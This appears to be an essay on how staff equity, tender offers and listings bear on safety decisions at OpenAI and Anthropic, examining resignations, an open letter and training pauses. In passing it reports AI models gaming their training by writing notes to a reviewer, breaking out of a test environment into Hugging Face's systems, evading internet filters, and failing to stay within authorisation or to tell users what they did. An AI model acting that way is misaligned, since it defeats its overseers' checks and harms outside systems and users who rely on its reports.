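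Written rules can outlast the people who wrote them, though successors may change them. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks, in December 2023, when Madry led the team. OpenAI kept a framework after he moved on, but the version it adopted in April 2025 no longer tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk. That version also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. A successor who arrives after a rule is written may not know which failure it was meant to prevent, and so may remove it too easily.

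Anthropic probably lost less knowledge when it changed its responsible scaling officer in October 2024. McCandlish passed the job to Jared Kaplan, a fellow co-founder who already knew the company's rules and test results. Both were still at Anthropic two years later, so Kaplan could ask McCandlish why the company had made a particular decision. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* describes Kaplan as chief science officer, a role that also gives him a say over the research that the rules constrain.

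## Evidence on staff motives and on reputation beyond the employer

Records of who stays at a lab do not show why. Staff often explain their motives in public, but someone who cares only about money can say the same things. Economists call such statements cheap talk because people lose nothing by making them. An anonymous survey is somewhat better evidence because it also reaches people who would not speak publicly, but respondents still lose nothing by misstating their motives. The strongest evidence comes from people who gave up money, provided they expected to lose it when they made the decision.

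### A letter from people who own shares

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow frontier development deliberately, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause.

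Most signers presumably hold equity in their employers, so they were asking for a way to slow down companies they partly owned. Even so, signing cost each of them almost nothing. Suppose a signer holds $10 million of shares and a coordinated slowdown would cut their price by 20%, or $2 million. If all of the roughly 1,200 signatures together made such a slowdown one percentage point more likely, the letter cost her $20,000 on average, and her own signature accounted for about $17 of that.

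A slowdown by every lab might also cost shareholders less than a slowdown by one lab alone, because no lab would lose customers to a faster competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back.

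Signers at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the most names on the list, had little to fear from their employers, because both companies endorsed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made on the day of publication, lists 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The anonymous signers could not gain a public reputation by signing, so they probably believed what they signed. A few named signers took a slightly bigger risk, such as Swante Scholz of Google, who wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

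According to figures quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind unit signed the letter. OpenAI's staff had sold more shares by then than Anthropic's, so if cash made people outspoken, one might expect a larger share of OpenAI's staff to have signed. But the staff numbers came from LinkedIn and included people in sales and administration, and Anthropic's chief executive signed, which probably encouraged its staff, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of money.

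The letter's wording also let people with very different views sign. David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that he was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Dylan Moore signed too, but wrote that the United States should keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, complained that the letter played down the risk. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it for the extra signatures. But it makes a signature weak evidence of how much delay the signer would accept.

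### Surveys without a price

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on when labs should stop development, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The paper gives no breakdown for lab staff. Almost anyone could agree with that statement, because each person can decide what "sufficiently" means. It also does not mention what respondents would lose in a pause.

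A more useful survey would ask lab staff anonymously, before and after a tender offer, how much of their equity they would give up for two more months of testing. If early cash weakens their concern for safety, the amounts should fall as a share of their wealth after the sale. No lab seems to have published such a survey.

### Refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years there. He refused to sign an exit agreement that included a promise never to criticise the company, although OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of people who refused. In a forum discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, and he confirmed that this total included the equity itself.

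The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later put the cost of Kokotajlo's refusal at $2 million or more, which would have left the family about $350,000. According to Quartz, OpenAI soon reversed the policy and said it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who did not sign. Kokotajlo therefore probably kept his units. But he thought he was losing them when he refused, and that belief is what matters for judging his motives.

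Kokotajlo wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he said at the time that he did not yet know what he would say. He told Patel that his forecast also played a part. He thought a transformation by superintelligent AI was likely by the end of the decade, and he asked himself what he would rather have once it was over. He added that his family already had plenty of money, so the loss made basically no difference to their well-being. By his own account, he found it easier to refuse because he had savings and expected money to matter less soon. The people most worried about AI may often share that expectation.

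He also said he had been more afraid than he needed to be, especially of accidentally breaking the law. He thinks some people would speak up if the law allowed them to tell the government about a dangerous project, even without protection from retaliation.

Former employees who signed OpenAI's exit papers were not necessarily choosing money over safety. Kokotajlo said that some of his friends signed on their last day without reading them. Others could reasonably have thought that OpenAI would not dare to sue if they signed and then criticised it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's finding that most former employees gave in to pressure, and that in two cases the papers expired after seven days.

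Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, made a similar choice shortly before. As Kokotajlo understood it, Aschenbrenner had worked there for less than a year and had no vested equity, but OpenAI offered to let some vest if he signed. He refused and, unlike Kokotajlo, probably lost the money.

### Resigning before the first shares vest

Jacob Coxon, whose warning about extinction came up earlier, left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said staff had to stay for six months before any equity vested. The size of his grant is not public, but if it vested evenly over four years, staying two more months would have given him an eighth of it. He would also have still been there in November, when Anthropic listed and its staff could begin selling on the stock market.

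Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could in principle gain if customers left Anthropic for OpenAI. But he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. A warning that damaged the whole industry would reduce the value of his OpenAI equity.

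He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors but feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do later, so his resignation is not evidence that it had cut corners. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably vested their stock.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Both men had signed the July letter, but only Coxon left. They could still believe equally strongly in the danger. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model's abilities, so by leaving he withdrew his labour from the activity that worried him. Someone who works on making models safe could share the worry and reasonably decide to stay.

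### Meta's offers in 2025

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, tried to buy Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. After she refused, he approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees, according to *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025). His main target was Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder. Startup Daily's *YEAH BUT NAH* relays that Tulloch's package could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, with bonuses and a large rise in Meta's shares. Meta disputed this description of the offer. Tulloch turned it down, and at that point nobody from the start-up had accepted an offer.

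The refusals did not last. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that several key employees of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

Many people accepted Meta's offers straight away. Fortune (2025) reported that at least seven OpenAI employees did so. Those who moved included Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models. Oneindia reported that Matt Deitke, a young researcher, accepted a package worth $250 million.

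Amodei said that Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some Anthropic staff "wouldn't even talk" to Zuckerberg. He refused to match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to other staff, and called the episode a "unifying moment", according to Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*. Amodei is describing his own employees, but his account fits Anthropic's high retention figures.

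Refusing Meta may also have paid off financially. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in May 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. An employee with $5 million of shares who turned down $100 million from Meta would have held shares worth about $120 million at the listing, before dilution. Nobody knew this in 2025, but someone who expected rapid growth could have refused Meta purely for financial reasons.

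| Who | Money given up or refused | What happened next | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Vested equity, about 85% of family wealth | OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity | He expected money to matter less soon |
| Coxon, Anthropic | All his Anthropic equity, two months before the first part vested | He still holds OpenAI equity | A warning carries more weight from someone with nothing to gain |
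| Tulloch, Thinking Machines | Up to $1.5 billion from Meta | He joined Meta months later | His own stake might have become worth more |
| Anthropic staff | Offers from Meta, amounts mostly unknown | Anthropic's value rose about 24-fold by the listing | They expected their shares to rise |

Kokotajlo's refusal is the strongest evidence in the table, because the money was already his and refusing gained him only the freedom to speak. The two Meta rows are weak evidence about whether staff care about safety, since someone can prefer one AI company to another without caring how carefully either tests its models.

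These cases all became known because they were striking. Suppose 500 people left a lab, 495 of them signed an agreement that banned them from mentioning it, and five refused. Journalists would hear mostly from the five. Journalists also miss people who gave up money quietly, for example by taking a job at a safety institute without ever applying to a lab. The cases show that some staff will give up a lot of money for their beliefs, but not how many would.

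### What scientists give up for the work they want

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had received several job offers. Offers from employers that let researchers pursue their own questions and publish the results paid roughly a quarter less than other offers to the same scientist.

Stern needed to compare offers made to the same person because better scientists tend to get both more pay and more freedom. Suppose a strong biologist can earn $90,000 at a firm that lets her publish or $120,000 at one that does not, while a weaker one can earn $60,000 or $80,000. If the stronger biologist takes the publishing job and the weaker one does not, the publishing job appears to pay $10,000 more, although each of them would earn a quarter less by choosing to publish. In Stern's data too, the lower pay for publishing jobs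 appeared only when he compared each scientist's own offers.

Researchers may accept the discount to help their careers rather than out of love of science. Publications make them known to future employers, so accepting $90,000 now may lead to a better-paid job later. Biologists who give up pay for the freedom to publish also might not do the same to make a product safer. Labs could test that directly by looking at safety researchers who received offers from both a lab and an outside testing organisation.

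Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, analyse what happens when workers share their employer's mission. Suppose a successful project is worth $800,000 to a lab, and a researcher's chance of success rises by ten percentage points for every $100,000 that success is worth to her. If she cares only about money, the lab's best offer is a $400,000 bonus for success, which gives a 40% chance of success. If she also values success itself at $200,000, the best bonus falls to $300,000 and the chance of success rises to 50%. The lab therefore gains by finding people who believe in its mission.

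The model also shows why a mission does not guarantee caution. Staff who believe in the mission work harder for whatever they think it requires, so they will hurry if they think the world is safer when their own lab leads. Besley and Ghatak add that a close match between staff and mission can make an organisation resist change. At a lab, staff might resist commercial pressure after a listing, or they might resist a slowdown.

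### Anthropic's worry about money

Mission-minded people are easiest to identify when a job pays less than the alternatives, because others will not apply. A job that may make its holder a multimillionaire attracts the others too. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), citing Axios, reports that Amodei has worried about this, and that in August 2026 Anthropic was asking candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares fell to zero.

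Candidates can easily say whatever they think an interviewer wants to hear, and the reward for doing so is large. One candidate wrote on an anonymous site that he had honestly said he would not be happy if the stock went to zero. A candidate who cared more about the money would have had a stronger reason to say the opposite. Some candidates already spend over $4,000 on interview coaching, according to Fore. The question may still help by warning recruits that their shares could lose value for the sake of safety.

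Anthropic risked or gave up more in its other responses. Its refusal to match Meta's offers risked losing the people who cared most about pay, although those who stayed kept shares that rose sharply in value. The founders' charitable pledge and the company's matching of staff donations also give people a use for their wealth besides personal spending. None of these measures tests whether a rich employee would accept a lower share price in return for a safer release.

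### How reputation works among AI researchers

A researcher's reputation depends on what people outside her company can connect with her name. They can read her papers, use the models she helped build and ask former colleagues about her. The career-concerns model predicts that she will work hardest on whatever these people notice and value.

Meta wanted to catch up, so unsurprisingly it courted people known for building AI systems rather than for making them safe. But even employers who value safety work have trouble seeing it, and researchers gain much more reputation from finding a danger than from taking time to look for one. A researcher who shows that a model hides its abilities can publish a paper. If she persuades her team to test for two more months and they find nothing, she has nothing to publish, although she may have been just as right to ask.

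| What a researcher does | What outsiders see | Who is likely to value it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a model more capable | A product or test scores, often within weeks | Competing labs and investors |
| Publishes a test that exposes dangerous behaviour | A paper with her name on it | Safety teams, institutes and governments |
| Delays a release, and the extra tests find nothing | Usually nothing | Colleagues who were there |
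| Resigns publicly over safety | News coverage | Safety organisations, though some labs may hesitate to hire her |

A reputation for caution can also lead to jobs in institutes and government. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. People also move from government to the labs. Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan had both advised the White House on AI before they signed the July letter, Ball as an OpenAI employee and Buchanan as a consultant to Anthropic. Officials who hope to work at a lab later have a reason not to offend it, which can weaken outside scrutiny. Public jobs pay far less than labs, so people with savings can take them more easily, which is a reason to give staff cash early.

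The forum discussion about Kokotajlo shows that caution can improve a person's reputation. simeon_c suggested that funders give him money or recognition, partly to encourage others to refuse such agreements. Another participant argued that signing one with a major lab should probably disqualify people from leading AI safety work. A third replied that ordinary confidentiality agreements were standard, but agreed that secret promises not to criticise were much worse. Kokotajlo later became widely known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how advanced AI might develop, so his refusal probably did his career little harm. He told Patel that he had expected only a small news story.

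This kind of reward works only if outsiders know who refused. OpenAI's agreement forbade signers to mention it, so outsiders could not tell a former employee who had signed from one who had no complaints. One participant proposed that researchers publicly list the agreements they had signed. Similarly, a researcher who argued against a launch usually cannot prove it without breaking confidentiality.

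Accidents can change what employers and colleagues admire. The July letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan, the incident seems to have caused alarm across the labs. Axios reported that even Sam Altman said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. A researcher who had called for more testing in June would have looked wiser by August, but only to people who knew about her earlier position.

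## Safety decisions taken close to a share sale or a listing

If the prospect of cash shortens people's horizons, we would expect labs to give up revenue or research time for safety less often in the months before their staff can sell shares. They would, for example, pause fewer training runs and cancel fewer releases. In the break-even example, an employee had the strongest financial reason to skip a safety measure during those months.

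The labs have held too few share sales for a proper statistical test. Suppose a lab makes four costly safety decisions a year, at random times. It would make one on average in the three months before a sale, but 37% of such periods would have none by chance. If the coming sale halved the rate, 61% would have none. A period with no such decisions would therefore be less than twice as likely if the sale halved the rate as if it had no effect.

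Outsiders know of nine sales at OpenAI and Anthropic, counting Anthropic's listing. Even with ten sales, if ten safety decisions were expected, there would be five or fewer by chance about 7% of the time. The actual evidence is weaker, because outsiders know little about the safety decisions that preceded the earlier sales. Sales also tend to follow funding rounds, when a lab has new investors and often a new model.

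### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Sam Altman on 16 November 2023 and announced the decision the next day, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" (Fortune, 2023). Staff were in the middle of a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was due to end in early December, according to *A breakdown of the OpenAI "boardroom coup" that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (Fortune, 2023). Investors led by the firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

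Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in doubt by Saturday. Three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did, according to an extract in The Loadstar.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting Mira Murati, then the technology chief, and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain Altman's dismissal or resign, or the executive team would quit. Microsoft announced that Altman and Greg Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, reports 700 signatures, and Entrepreneur reports 95% of staff, which are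 consistent for a company of about 740 people.

Altman was chief executive again by late Tuesday night, and the share sale was going ahead again. OpenAI then gave staff an extra month to take part, until 5 January 2024, according to HRKatha.

It is unclear whether Altman's dismissal was a safety decision. HRKatha attributed it to disagreements over the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for it, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it, according to Fortune (2024). She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Directors can't judge whether a launch is safe if they don't hear about it beforehand, so the complaint about candour was partly about safety.

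Most of the directors could not hold a stake in OpenAI, so they could not profit from the sale. Their decision is therefore weak evidence of how people behave when they stand to make money. The staff's reaction is more relevant because many employees stood to make money from the sale.

### Did staff sign to save the sale?

Employees had a lot to lose if the share price fell. Units worth $3 million at the tender price would have been worth just under $1 million at OpenAI's April valuation of about $28 billion. But the mass departure threatened in the letter would have hurt the share price more than Altman's absence. A company that had lost nearly all its staff would be worth very little, so signing protected the employees' money only if the board gave in.

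The sale also can't explain every signature. OpenAI still had a one-year vesting cliff in 2023, so employees who had joined within the past year had no vested equity to sell. OpenAI was growing, so it must have had many such employees, and nearly all of them signed, though they may still have cared about their unvested equity.

Employees had many other reasons to sign. The board had not explained itself, and Carter took the letter as a sign of loyalty to Altman, since some people signed even though they said they could lose their work visas if they had to quit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who did not sign, later said there had been pressure to do so. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent new one. Once most colleagues had signed, signing carried little risk and may have been safer than not signing.

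Ilya Sutskever helped to remove Altman and then joined the threat to quit. He said at the time that he deeply regretted his part (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). In a deposition in October 2025, a lawyer asked him whether he had worried that weekend about losing his OpenAI equity. He said he had not, and on his own lawyer's instructions he declined to say what it had been worth. He was under oath, but a statement about his worries two years earlier would be hard to disprove.

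He also recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replying that this could be consistent with the company's mission. Staff who believed the executives could have signed to save their work, their colleagues' jobs or their equity, and their signatures would look the same in each case.

Altman held no shares, so he had almost no financial stake in the sale. But money was among the board's complaints about him. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, directors had been surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which he said did not benefit him.

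The episode suggests that a pending sale can make it harder to remove a leader. The directors had considered dismissing Altman for more than a month. If they had waited until the sale closed, staff would already have been paid for their shares and would have had less to lose from a fall in OpenAI's value. The directors might still have lost, because staff would have kept most of their other reasons for signing.

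### The decisions of 2026

The table sets the main safety decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made public in 2026 beside the nearest chance for staff to sell.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Safety decision | Nearest chance to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Drops its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards | Tender offer opens the same week |
| February | Anthropic | Discards three days of training on its Mythos Preview model | Tender offer opens the same month |
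| April | Anthropic | Freezes its training environments for about a month, moves staff to security work and withholds Mythos from the public | Tender offer ends the same month |
| July–August | Anthropic | Pauses some outside tests and higher-risk training | Draft listing papers filed on 1 June, trading from 19 November |
| Not public | Anthropic | Delays the first stage of training a new model by more than a month | Disclosed in the public filing of 26 October |
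| July–August | OpenAI | Pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | Buyback from staff in August |
| Late September | OpenAI | Halts training of some of its most advanced models | Listing no longer planned for 2026 |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Listing no longer planned for 2026 |

Only the first decision loosened a safeguard, which is some evidence that the prospect of cash did not make the companies careless. But cautious decisions are probably overrepresented in this list, because a company has good reason to announce that it has paused training and much less reason to announce that it has cut a test short.

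### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe.

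The timing looks bad because Anthropic was about to let current and former staff with at least a year's service sell shares to outside investors, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. But the price was the same as in a fundraising earlier that month, so weakening the pledge could not raise what staff received in this sale, though it could have raised the value of the shares they kept. A full rewrite of the policy presumably took months, so the two events may have fallen in the same week by chance.

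Competition explains the change better than the tender offer does. Anthropic held the same position eight months later, when its staff were waiting for a listing rather than a tender offer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the prospectus made clear that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, although it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Competition is still partly a financial motive, because falling behind would also hurt the share price. The dates don't show whether Anthropic acted out of fear that worse labs would win or fear of losing customers.

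### Anthropic's pauses before its listing

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February. The model was learning to fool its training process, for example by writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments because staff were producing new ones faster than its systems could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

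That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Around the same time, it said it would not release Mythos publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo.

These decisions cost money, but some of them also protected the business. A model that cheats in training is a worse product. Anthropic delayed the new model because it wanted to protect its model and other intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). That served shareholders as well as safety, since a thief who copied the model would take much of what shareholders own. The filing does not seem to include a date for the delay, so its timing relative to the tender offer is unknown.

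The summer pauses are a better test because the listing price had not yet been set. After its models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. It said it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. Some of the riskiest environments were still paused on 31 August, less than three months before staff could sell on the stock market.

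If the pauses had cut the listing price by 1%, the 315 million shares that staff and others could sell on the first day would have been worth about $260 million less. The founders sold few shares in the offering, so each would have received only about $2.8 million less in cash, although each would have lost about $200 million on paper.

Several other motives could explain the pauses:

- **Exposure.** The UK's AI Security Institute had reported a separate incident with an Anthropic model on 4 August, so the company could not have kept its problems private.
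- **Investors.** Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research said the immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for whether AI companies could scale, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic may have wanted to fix the problem before investors asked about it.
- **Liability.** Its prospectus said that its insurance and contracts might not cover the harm its models caused, according to IBTimes Australia.

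If the second motive mattered, the coming listing made Anthropic more careful. That is the opposite of the horizon problem, and it fits the case where buyers know about enough of the risk to punish carelessness. But the prospectus did not present caution as a selling point. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that it warned safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to less constrained competitors, and thezvi thought it played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

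It is impossible to tell from the share price what the pauses cost. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion early in October, then at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and lower still after technology shares fell on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Slower growth and a weak market are enough to explain these falls without the pauses. The final price of $83 was still above Anthropic's target of $70 to $78, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

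Before the listing, Anthropic also refused to lift restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its technology, and the Defense Department barred it as a supplier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, whereas a company gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic made such a call on 4 June, days after it submitted its draft listing papers.

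### OpenAI's pauses around the August buyback

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives as reasons the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. According to mtslive, this was the first time OpenAI had announced limits on further training rather than a delay to a release.

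OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed just to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Even $15 million is about 0.2% of what OpenAI paid staff for their shares that month.

This is a weak test of the horizon hypothesis because OpenAI's buyback used the price set in March. A pause in August could not lower what staff received unless OpenAI cancelled the sale, so the sellers had no immediate financial reason to oppose one.

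The obvious rival explanation is that OpenAI had little choice but to pause, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and continuing as before would have invited regulators to step in. The pause also did not delay customers for long, since OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in early September.

By late September OpenAI had again stopped training some of its most advanced models, after an agent got around internet filters and reached a public chatbot. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

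Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* describes the pressure OpenAI was under. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Shelving the model was also less expensive than it sounds, because OpenAI planned to keep training the same base model for later versions and had introduced two other GPT-6 models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Still, Anthropic launched a competing model on the same day, so the decision probably lost OpenAI some business.

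OpenAI responded more strongly after staff had been able to sell shares. In August, the month of the buyback, it paused some training for two weeks. In September it stopped training again and cancelled a release. Money from the sale may have made people more willing to accept delay, but the stronger response could also be explained by a second incident, with a court case and a Senate hearing under way. Two responses are too few to tell these explanations apart.

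### When safety moves the listing

Altman's own comments gave the horizon hypothesis some support. On 29 September he said that he did not want to "barrel, all guns blazing, towards an IPO", and that listing during a period of change could add pressure to put investors ahead of safety (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*). He also said that it would be bad for the world if OpenAI waited too long.

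Altman had other reasons to delay OpenAI's listing. SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after its listing, and markets were volatile (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how investors received Anthropic first. Private investors were also willing to cover OpenAI's losses, which came to $39 billion in 2025 (Marketplace, 2026, *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*).

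If Altman meant what he said, the delay shows how comparing the dates of safety decisions and listings can mislead. Pauses and cancelled releases would rarely appear just before a listing if labs postponed their listings whenever they had serious safety trouble. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the prospect of cash makes labs less cautious, when the labs had delayed their listings out of caution.

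### What the dates can and can't settle

Anthropic slowed its own training with pauses in the summer, after it had filed for a listing but before investors had set the price at which it would sell shares. The pauses show that an expected share sale does not always stop a company from being cautious. Anthropic's reasons may have included investors and liability as well as safety, but this would be true whichever of them applied.

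The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that the prospect of cash sometimes makes labs a little less careful. Nobody knows how long Anthropic would have paused in a year without a listing, or whether OpenAI would have paused for four weeks instead of two if its staff had already sold. Lapses can also be hard to see from outside. Anthropic's reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left the environments in use for longer, and outsiders learned about this only because Anthropic published it.

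The people who made the decisions were also a poor test of the hypothesis, because Altman has almost no OpenAI shares to sell and Anthropic's founders could sell only a small fraction of theirs in 2026. The hypothesis applies best to managers and researchers who have large vested holdings and a say over testing. Neither company has disclosed what those people recommended.
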